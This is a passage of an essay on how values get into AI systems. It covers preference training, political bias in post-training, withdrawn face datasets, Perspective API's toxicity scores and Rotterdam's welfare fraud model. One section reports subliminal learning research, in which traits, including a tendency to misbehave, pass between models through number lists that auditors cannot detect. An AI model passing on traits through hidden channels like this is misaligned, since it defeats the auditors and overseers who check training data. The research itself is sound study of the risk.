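Training on two popular preference datasets then changed the models' stances much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar stance and differed mainly in style. Obi's audit of Anthropic's preference data had also found almost identical values in the preferred and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe this as "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong, because one training algorithm made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely, a bigger shift than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

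The team tested its explanation by generating a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Preferences could now change the models' stances, but how much depended on the algorithm. When training favored the supportive answers, DPO made support for immigration 53 points more likely in the small Llama, and SimPO made it 15 points more likely. PPO had no effect on support, probably because it penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. An engineer who chose PPO because it was familiar would therefore have kept most of the stances that the example answers had produced, perhaps unknowingly.

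### Identical answers, different histories

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They took American survey questions on which the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 datasets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They first trained every model on example answers, then trained some with DPO, some with GRPO (which reinforces the better of several answers the model produces), and some with both, in either order.

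On questions that the training had covered, all five procedures exaggerated the mixture. One reason is that if 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer, a model that always picks the most likely answer will give the Democratic one every time. But the exaggeration remained when the team looked at the probabilities of all the answers, so this can't be the whole explanation. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers matched the mixture much more closely.

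The team also tried to remove preferences that a model had already learned. A second round of training on a roughly even mixture of example answers removed the preference, however one-sided the model was. DPO with an even mixture left the preference almost unchanged, and a strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting models, no mixture restored the balance when the procedure included GRPO. Training a biased model on balanced data may therefore leave it biased.

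Models that give similar answers can also react differently to pressure. The table shows Llama models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training. The percentages are the share of those answers that became Republican after each intervention.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt told the model to give the Republican answer | Team partly undid the last stage | Team trained the model on Republican answers |
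|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The 59% is unsurprising, since undoing the stage that reversed a preference should tend to bring back the old one. The first column is more informative because it shows that a single instruction changed far more answers in the models that had started out neutral. An auditor who only counted Democratic and Republican answers might have rated all these models the same.

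In a final experiment, Liu and colleagues used pairs of models with opposite preferences as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school arithmetic, and smaller student models learned from the answers, a process called distillation. In every combination, the two teachers' students came to differ in the same direction as the teachers. A general knowledge test might include a few political questions, but it is hard to see how a student could learn party preferences from arithmetic.

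### A liking for owls in a list of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists.
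4. They asked this student model questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student named owls much more often than a control model trained on ordinary lists. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency to misbehave. The effect did not carry over when the teacher and student had different base models.

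van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the central result and tried new targets. After learning from the number lists of a teacher with an instruction to love Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians. The control model named him in about 0.06%. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell an animal-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, so an auditor with the same tool would have found almost nothing.

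The effect is uneven. Some Qwen student models named dogs, elephants or tigers less often after training on lists from teacher models meant to favour those animals, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a 2026 paper on detecting such transfer, found that animal preferences passed through all eight new tasks tested.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long strings of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the number lists the model writes. A student model can imitate those lists by learning a similar shift, which also makes it more likely to name cats.

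Their experiments support this account. When the team removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the preference. Cancelling the learned shift in a student removed more than half of its preference, and adding the shift to an untrained copy made that copy favour the animal. The account also explains why the effect fails between unrelated models, since the direction that represents cats in one model may have no clear meaning in another. It doesn't easily explain the distillation experiment with party preferences, in which Llama teachers influenced Qwen and OLMo students.

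### An artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original table of weights *W* alone and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

**new weights = *W* + (α / *r*) × *BA***

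Here α controls the size of the change, and the rank *r* is the width of the thin tables. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8 trains only 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak at very low ranks, grew stronger as the rank rose, and then faded. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues found the same in the three models they tested.

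The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, researchers trained student models on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When asked about animals under the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves in 98% of answers. With an empty prompt, they did so in 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

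These results narrow the original claim but don't refute it. LoRA is a common way to adapt language models, so a side effect of LoRA could affect many real products. Cloud and colleagues also got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether those results depended on LoRA. According to Blank and colleagues, Cloud's team also saw the effect in much smaller neural networks after a single step of an ordinary training method.

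*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the original researchers, has since shown that skills such as counting letters can pass between models in the same way. The student models were all trained with LoRA, and letter counting did not pass to a model with a different base. So data that looks meaningless can carry a trait between models with a shared base, at least with LoRA and a similar prompt, but nobody has shown that this happens under every kind of training.

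This makes a dataset's origin as important to an auditor as its contents. An auditor who checks every line of a number dataset and finds only numbers still needs to know which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and which model will learn from it.

### Causes, correlations and content

Tracing can establish that something caused a value to appear in a model's answers, that two things are correlated, or that a model ranks some answers above others. The list of best and worst words establishes only the last of these, since it shows that a reward model ranks "freedom" above "opportunity" but not where that ranking came from.

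To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same. The experiments with different base models did this, as did the ones that removed a direction from a teacher's activations. Swapping WildChat for Alpaca changed the models' stances on immigration, so the choice of dataset mattered. But the two datasets also differ in length, tone and subject matter, so the swap doesn't prove that WildChat's neutral answers made the models neutral. Researchers could test that by rewriting only the stance of the relevant answers and training the models again.

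A correlation can help predict the effects of training even when its cause hasn't been established. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each changed the models' behaviour on other values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05), but similarity between the activations the values produced inside the model predicted them much better (0.45). An auditor who knows only that a company trained its model to be "empathetic" therefore has little idea what else the training changed.

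### Does the model hold the value?

Bhatia and colleagues treat a model's value as an underlying position that its answers reveal. On that definition, a model that usually supports immigration when people ask about it has a pro-immigration value. This is convenient for measurement, but many people would also expect a person's values to persist across settings, withstand some pressure and affect other decisions.

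The liking for wolves fails the first test because it nearly disappeared when the system prompt changed. Some of the party preferences pass the second, at least in that they persisted despite a direct instruction. Training a model on one value often changes how it acts on others, which suggests that its values are more than separate habits of answering particular questions.

People don't always pass such tests either. The annotator who rated a routine reply to "Hello" inconsistently surely has values, but no settled view about greetings. Researchers could also judge models one value at a time. This would still only measure behavior, which would not satisfy people who think that holding a value requires conscious concern.

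On Pitt's definition, only people can have values, so no result of this kind could show that a model has one. Miller's definition fits reward models well, because they rank answers and developers use the rankings to train chatbots. For Kroes and van de Poel, a model embodies a value only if someone designed it for the sake of that value. Probably nobody at Meta or Google set out to make one model favour freedom and the other favour love, so on their account neither model embodies its preference.

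The Trump experiment shows that a model's values can have a known source even if nobody involved held those values. Researchers can trace the student's answers to an instruction they wrote themselves, although the student never saw it and the number lists express no political opinion. The researchers wrote the instruction to test a method, so it is not evidence of whom they vote for.

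## What happens when a dataset or classifier outlasts its makers' control?

A team that has published a dataset can delete only its own copy. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, to help researchers improve face recognition. It had gathered the pictures from the web without their subjects' consent. According to *Microsoft Celeb*, a history of the dataset by the campaign project Exposing.ai, many of these "celebrities" were journalists, academics or activists who needed an online presence for their work. Microsoft also published a list of a million names so that researchers could look for more pictures. The list included Trevor Paglen, who later co-wrote *Excavating AI*.

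Microsoft closed the dataset's website in 2019, within days of the second of two critical reports. (Accounts differ on the month, ranging from April to June.) The company told the Financial Times it did so "because the research challenge is over".

### Copies of copies

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced how other researchers used MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild. DukeMTMC was video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, for developing software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Its makers also withdrew it in 2019, and one of them apologized for breaking ethics-board guidelines. Labeled Faces in the Wild, from 2007, is used to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. Its makers kept it online but added a warning in 2019 that good results on it don't make a program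 suitable for commercial use.

The team read 946 papers that cited these datasets or the altered versions and models that other people had made from them.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' action in 2019 | Withdrew it | Withdrew it | Added a warning |
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
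| Papers in the sample that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

In 2020, the year after the withdrawals, papers in the sample used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers, so the totals were probably around 270 and 365. Even these are low estimates, because the team could not find every derivative and did not examine use inside companies. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by the same researchers, counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal.

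Most of this use went through derivatives. The team could no longer find the original Duke videos, but two derived datasets still contained images from them. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of pedestrians cropped from the videos, and researchers used it far more than the videos. Making it apparently took no new labelling, since a program could cut out the figures that the dataset's makers had already marked. MS-Celeb-1M was even easier to obtain. Two public archives hosted the original, five derived datasets contained its pictures, and 20 code repositories contained models already trained on it.

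Some of the people handing out copies were prominent in the field. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a competition at a major conference in October 2019. Huawei provided $5,000 in prize money. The next month, researchers at Microsoft itself published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M for training, and they released a smaller version of the dataset.

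### The rules disappeared first

Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and forbade redistributing the dataset or its derivatives. The licence was on the website, so its official copy disappeared when Microsoft closed the site, but the photographs stayed in circulation. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, and 18 of the repositories had licences that permit commercial use. It is unclear whether a dataset's licence covers a model trained on it. One commenter in an online discussion wrote that more or less everyone assumes it doesn't, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did.

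Derivatives can also add judgements that the makers never made. Of the 41 derivatives the team examined, counting both datasets and kinds of trained model, 21 enabled new uses, such as recognizing people who wear masks. Seven added new labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". To make one of the datasets, Racial Faces in the Wild, researchers took photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had labelled with names, and ran them through commercial software that estimated each person's race. They then used the estimates to sort people into four groups.

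Labeled Faces in the Wild is a different case, because its makers did not withdraw it. Its photographs did not have to change for it to go from an adequate test for comparing research prototypes to a poor basis for selling software to the police. In 2010 the best program got 84.5% of the test right, which was too poor for most products, but by 2021 the best score was 99.9%. Companies had supplied only 3 of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The makers had once advertised the variety of their pictures, since earlier collections mostly came from laboratories, but in 2019 they warned that the pictures scarcely covered many groups of people.

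### Seven years later

Later evidence shows that use has continued, but it comes from individual papers rather than a comparable count, so it can't show whether use has risen or fallen. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) names DukeMTMC as one of the two most widely used datasets in the work it covers, and *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) tests models on the cropped version. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026) uses Labeled Faces in the Wild and MS1MV3, a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with about five million photographs.

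Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, also trained models on MS1MV3 and did not mention that Microsoft had withdrawn the original. They looked for mistakes that had survived earlier rounds of cleaning. Nearly 1,900 people appeared under more than one label, about 1% of the pictures showed things like cartoons or statues, and removing near-duplicates cut the collection by 15% while very slightly improving accuracy. So researchers are still improving the dataset seven years after the original's withdrawal. None of the five defects they looked for concerns whether the people in the pictures had agreed to be included.

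One reason researchers keep using old data is to compare their results with earlier ones. The 2025 review gives fair comparison as its reason for focusing on DukeMTMC and one other dataset. A researcher who switches to a new dataset has to rerun earlier methods on it or give up the comparison.

Peng and colleagues point out that neither Microsoft nor the Duke team clearly told people to stop using the data. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) identifies several withdrawn datasets that kept circulating, and notes that the field has no standard way of withdrawing one. A researcher who finds a dead link may reasonably assume that the site was poorly maintained, not that the dataset was withdrawn. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that leading conferences now caution against using retracted data, but it lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable and a cleaned copy, MS1MV2, as available. Some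 teams still use withdrawn data but limit what they release. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports results on three versions of the Duke data but withholds the trained models and the data-processing code, citing ethical and legal considerations.

Complete deletion would also have a drawback. Crawford and Paglen, who are critics of these datasets, worry about ones that disappear, because people can't study the assumptions in a dataset they can't see. If a product's owner keeps using a model trained on the missing data, the product's critics can no longer examine that data for evidence.

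### Google's toxicity score

A company that keeps a classifier on its own servers can withdraw it much more thoroughly. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API, an online service that rates comments. A website's software sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower categories such as insults and threats. The service grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia that produced Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset of personal attacks.

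Perspective was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Reddit. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They think researchers adopted it partly because other researchers already had, which made results comparable. People give the same reason for staying with the Duke data.

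Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end on 31 December 2026. It attributes the decision to advances in AI, falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. Nobody outside Google can keep the model running, but many datasets and language models already depend on its past scores.

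### "And" in public, "or" in the labels

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training data joined these two conditions with "or", so annotators could call a comment toxic if it met either one.

| Comment | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable? | Likely to make people leave? | Public definition | Labelling scheme |
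|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vicious insult to a newcomer | yes | yes | toxic | toxic |
| A teasing insult between old friends | yes | no | not toxic | toxic |
| A courteous, endless account of a tax dispute | no | yes | not toxic | toxic |
| "Thanks, that fixed it" | no | no | not toxic | not toxic |

The labelling scheme could cover many more comments than the public definition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of a forum's comments are rude, 8% would make people leave, and 5% are both. The public definition covers only the 5%, while the labelling scheme covers 12% + 8% − 5% = 15%, three times as many. Outsiders can't calculate the real numbers because Jigsaw did not publish how its annotators reached their answers. But a newspaper editor who read the definition and thought it sensibly narrow was using a broader standard.

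The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations attracted larger trees of replies. They conclude that Jigsaw treated a reaction that varies between readers as though it were a property of the text. That seems right, but neither result refutes Jigsaw's definition, because an insult can drive away its target while other people keep reading, and time spent on a feed isn't the same as willingness to join a discussion.

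The score is hard to interpret. Jigsaw adjusted it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which is unlike almost any real forum. On a site with far fewer toxic comments, a score of 0.7 can therefore mean much less than a 70% chance of toxicity. People who used the scores still had to choose a threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues found that they often didn't report it.

### From comment sections to language models

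A publisher that uses Perspective to sort comments for its moderators can see the comments and overrule the score. But researchers soon used the tool where nobody would look at individual cases.

| How the papers used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Tested or graded language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtered text before training language models | 29 |
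| Criticized or reviewed it | 18 |

Before training a language model, developers run Perspective over a huge collection of text and discard whatever it flags. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this. Other researchers used the scores as labels for new datasets instead of paying annotators. To test whether a finished language model was abusive, developers had it write thousands of passages and scored them with Perspective. Two popular sets of tests, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, had the tool built in.

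Each of these uses is defensible by itself. The trouble comes when one project depends on several of them:

1. Researchers score a collection of comments with Perspective and label everything above some threshold, often 0.7, as toxic.
2. They train a new classifier on those labels.
3. They test the new classifier on other comments that Perspective has labelled.
4. The new classifier gets a high mark if it agrees with Perspective, including where Perspective is wrong.

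Suppose a forum's members consider 100 of 1,000 comments abusive. Perspective flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 60 friendly comments because of their dialect. One new classifier gives every comment the same label as Perspective, and another gives every comment the same label as the members.

| | Copies Perspective | Agrees with the members |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 140 | 100 |
| Accuracy against Perspective's labels | 100% | 92% |
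| Accuracy against the members' judgements | 92% | 100% |

A researcher with only Perspective's labels would choose the first classifier and count the second one's better classifications as errors. This would happen even if nobody preferred Perspective's standard to the members', because the researcher doesn't have the members' answers.

Language models add a step to this loop. If the filter removes a lot of friendly text in the dialect, a model trained on the remaining text will seldom write in that dialect. Perspective then gives the model's writing low toxicity scores, and the developer reports that filtering worked, even though the scores are low partly because the model can't write the way some of its users do.

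Hartmann and colleagues say that this process amplifies errors, but in the example with two classifiers, the copy flags the same 60 friendly comments as the original. The error spreads to a new tool and becomes harder to notice, but it doesn't grow. It could grow if each round of filtering left less dialect for the next classifier to learn from. The review describes its evidence for the loop as qualitative and leaves measurement to later work, so the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

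### The year the prompts became less toxic

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that researchers give to a language model to see whether it continues with something abusive. Perspective's scores determined which openings counted as toxic. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group, but warned that it might not announce all of them there.

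When a team led by Pozzobon rescored the collection with a later version, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic openings fell by 49%, from roughly 20,000 to roughly 10,000, although the text had not changed. The order of the 37 language models in HELM's toxicity ranking also changed. A developer who compared a new model's current score with an old model's published score could have reported progress that came entirely from Google's update.

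Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its classifier. Slurs change and people invent code words to get past filters, so a version frozen in 2017 would have become steadily worse at finding abuse. The later scores may well have been more accurate, but users who had chosen a threshold of 0.7 to suit their site's policy were now enforcing a different policy, and most had no way to know.

### Errors across dialects and languages

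Like the classifiers that Sap and colleagues studied, Perspective flagged African American English too often. It also too often flagged slurs that gay and transgender people had reclaimed, and an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Words for minorities appeared disproportionately often in the abusive comments in its training data, so the model treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity. It also missed a good deal of hatred that contained no obviously hateful words.

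Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. A website with a threshold of 0.7 would have deleted the English insult and published the Hindi one.

German speakers had the reverse problem. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German and Italian tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, then scored English translations of the same tweets. The median score of the German tweets fell from 0.132 to 0.012 in translation. The Italian tweets' scores hardly changed when the same software translated them, which suggests that the German scores didn't fall simply because translation softened the language. On average, a moderator would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are seldom insulting, also showed a bias.

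Nogara and colleagues also noticed that a handful of values, repeated exactly to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. This looks much more like a technical fault than a judgement about Germans, but the team couldn't find the cause from outside Jigsaw. Strictly, their results apply only to the versions running in 2022 and 2023, since Jigsaw could have changed the model afterwards.

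The same obstacle affects the other errors. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. If Perspective penalizes a dialect, the reason could be the annotators' attitudes, their instructions, or the particular comments they saw. An outsider who measures the penalty still can't tell which of these caused it.

Jigsaw deserves credit for how much of this is known. Jigsaw itself published the failure on "I am a gay man", released training data, and ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias, which commercial providers rarely do. In one set of realistic tests, Perspective did badly at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism in their review is not evidence that Perspective was worse than tools "nobody can inspect". A company that publishes nothing about its classifier will attract fewer papers about its mistakes.

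### Tools that could replace it

Jigsaw tells users in its notice that various tools inspired by Perspective already exist. Choosing one means choosing both who decides what counts as harmful and which parts of the tool can change without the user's knowledge.

| | Who decides what counts as harmful | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the labels in its public competitions | Little, if the user keeps one copy |
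| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories | The model behind an unchanging name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy | The policy, if nobody records its versions |

Detoxify is the open toxicity classifier researchers use most. Its makers trained it on data from three of Jigsaw's competitions, so it will go on applying Jigsaw's concept of toxicity after Jigsaw has stopped doing so. It covers only seven languages, and its documentation warns that it will probably score swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention. A site that moves from Perspective to Detoxify can keep and inspect the model, but it will still be judging comments by Jigsaw's standard.

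Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that judge text against a written policy, which the user supplies along with the text. Using the same model, a forum for football fans could allow swearing but ban threats, and a forum for children could ban both. Perspective would have given both forums the same score for the same comment, and they could only have set different thresholds. Changing a threshold makes a site stricter or more lenient about everything at once, so the football forum could not have used it to ban threats while allowing swearing.

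This puts the main choice in words that people can read and dispute. In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment with Bluesky posts, adding detailed rules to short descriptions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged, which suggests that the wording matters. But somebody still has to write the policy, and a moderator in a hurry may copy one from another site. Hartmann and colleagues add that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. If a manager deletes an exception for reclaimed slurs without telling anyone, members will find out much as Perspective's users did.

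A clear policy also can't help a model that misunderstands the comment. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing, and on harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as one that quotes an insult to object to it. Three of the systems were recent "guard" models, which judge text under a broad safety policy. The table gives their results in English and in Hindi written with Latin letters, as people often type it.

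| | Hateful sentences missed, English | Hateful sentences missed, Hindi | Harmless sentences flagged, English | Harmless sentences flagged, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15% | 72% | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 9% | 77% | 26% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 1% | 40% | 61% | 57% |

The larger Qwen3Guard was much better than the smaller one in English but no better in Hindi. PolyGuard missed fewer hateful sentences in both languages, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues found that all three models were barely better than chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in Hindi. With these models, Hindi speakers would not have received equal protection even if a policy had promised it.

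These results are only indirect evidence about Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which the team did not test. The three guard models are meant to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds its own safety systems. They disclose this, and the team used public test sentences and open models, so others can repeat the work.

### Values that stay and values that shift

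The withdrawn face datasets are the clearest case so far of data continuing to serve a purpose that its makers no longer publicly support. Miller's argument from endurance fits them well, except that the photographs outlasted the licence, which was where Microsoft had written down what it thought people should and shouldn't do. Anyone who wants limits to travel with a dataset needs to do more than post them on a web page.

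Pitt would look for the values in the new users, since they choose to train on the data. Some of them surely think that research on faces justifies using pictures without consent. But a student who downloads MS1MV3 because every earlier paper reports results on it may never have heard of the withdrawal, and has no view on consent. Pitt could call the student negligent, perhaps fairly, but that describes a value the student failed to consider, and the practice of using people's faces without asking them continues.

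With Perspective, the name and the public definition stayed the same while the judgements changed, so any answer about which values it carried has to specify a date. The embodiment accounts probably differ on what happened when Jigsaw retrained it. Kroes and van de Poel could say that Jigsaw designed every version to protect civil discussion, so each embodied the same value and served it better or worse. Miller defines a value as a basis for ranking, and the new version ranked thousands of sentences differently. That could mean a new value, or the same value applied more accurately to slang.

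An experiment could help separate these. Researchers would explain any slang in the disputed sentences, ask people to judge them by one fixed standard, and compare the answers with the scores from both versions. If the new version matched people's judgements mainly where the slang had changed, Jigsaw had updated its facts. If it also passed plain insults that the old version had flagged, the standard had become more lenient. But this requires scores from both versions for the same sentences, and Jigsaw kept no public archive of old models.

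Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that people can still study the tool next year. Researchers can't use the archive to score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave to annotators. Meta did something similar in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

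Without such a release, the hardest effects to trace will be in language models that learned from filtered text. An engineer may notice in 2027 that a model understands one dialect poorly. The engineer won't find a label in the training data that explains this, because the filter removed text in that dialect, and the classifier that rejected it will no longer be running.

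## How people are affected when a classifier judges them

A classifier that helps a government decide whom to suspect can leave someone unable to pay rent, a much more serious harm than having a comment wrongly deleted. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud and investigated many of those with the highest scores. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this system because journalists obtained the model, its code and the data behind it.

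### Rotterdam's data and model

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. According to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that examined the system with WIRED magazine, the city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Honest mistakes counted as fraud, so someone who forgot to report a small change in income got the same label as someone who hid a second job.

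WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) reports that the data covered 12,707 people. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Officials had chosen many of the others because of anonymous tips or as part of checks on a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

Selecting people this way can teach a model a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women have broken a rule. The city checks 100 men at random and finds 21 violations, then checks 100 women whom neighbours have reported and finds 50. A model trained on these 200 people would learn that women are more than twice as likely as men to have broken a rule. Rotterdam declined to say in detail how it had selected the people in its data, so outsiders can't tell which groups this affected. The data also included only 52 people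 under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine yes/no questions, such as whether they are female, and assigns each person a number. The learning algorithm builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined numbers give a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and treated the top tenth as high-risk, and investigators examined about 1,000 of them a year. Because the threshold depended on rank, a tenth of the city's recipients would be treated as high-risk however honest they all were.

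### From a caseworker's note to a ground for suspicion

The model had 315 inputs, including the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Of these, 54 came from caseworkers' impressions, such as how someone dressed or coped with setbacks. A caseworker may record that a client seems dispirited because the client needs support before looking for work. The scoring system used such notes differently:

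1. The caseworker typed a remark in a comment field.
2. The software turned any remark into a 1 and an empty field into a 0.
3. The learning algorithm looked for links between these numbers and the "fraud" labels.
4. The model used those links when it next scored the client.

The second step discarded what the caseworker had written, so "Shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The third step turned a note about what a client needed into evidence about whether they were cheating. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their comments would affect a risk score. Like the workers who described school meals without seeing the rule, caseworkers recorded a feature without having to decide whether it should count against anyone.

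WIRED reports that the model treated signs of low self-esteem as grounds for suspicion once a caseworker had entered a comment. But Lighthouse found that leaving the "attitude" field empty slightly raised the score for a migrant with poor Dutch. So a caseworker who knew about the scoring and wanted to protect a client would not have known whether to write the note.

### How the journalists tested the model

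Lighthouse sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, as it explains in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included the data, without names or postcodes, in the source code of charts it sent. It also handed over the model when faced with possible court action.

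The journalists first compared real groups, such as the women and men in the data. The model satisfies a standard called statistical parity if

**P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)**

Men and women in the data may score differently because of other traits, such as age. The team therefore made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. Any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from how the model used a person's sex.

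| Comparison | How often the model flagged the first group, relative to the second | What the team compared |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times | Copies that differed only in sex |
| Poor and good speakers of Dutch | about 2.2 times | Copies that differed only in language skills |
| Parents and non-parents | slightly over 2 times | Real groups |
| People with and without money problems | over 2 times | Real groups |
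| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | over 5 times | Copies that differed in several traits |

Parenthood itself explained only a little of the gap between parents and others. Most of the gap came from traits that often go with having children, such as a past relationship.

These tests can't show whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the "fraud" labels. Even the labels might not have settled the question, because they partly depend on where officials look, as arrest records do.

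### How well the scores predicted violations

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this means that investigators found violations 50% more often among the people the model flagged, about 32% of those people had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people chosen at random.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the extra hundred or so violations would include honest mistakes, and more than two-thirds of the investigations would still have been of people who had done nothing wrong.

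### What happened to the people flagged

A high score didn't end anyone's benefits automatically, and the city says its staff always made the final decision. The investigation could still be frightening. Some investigators only checked documents, while others visited people's homes, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

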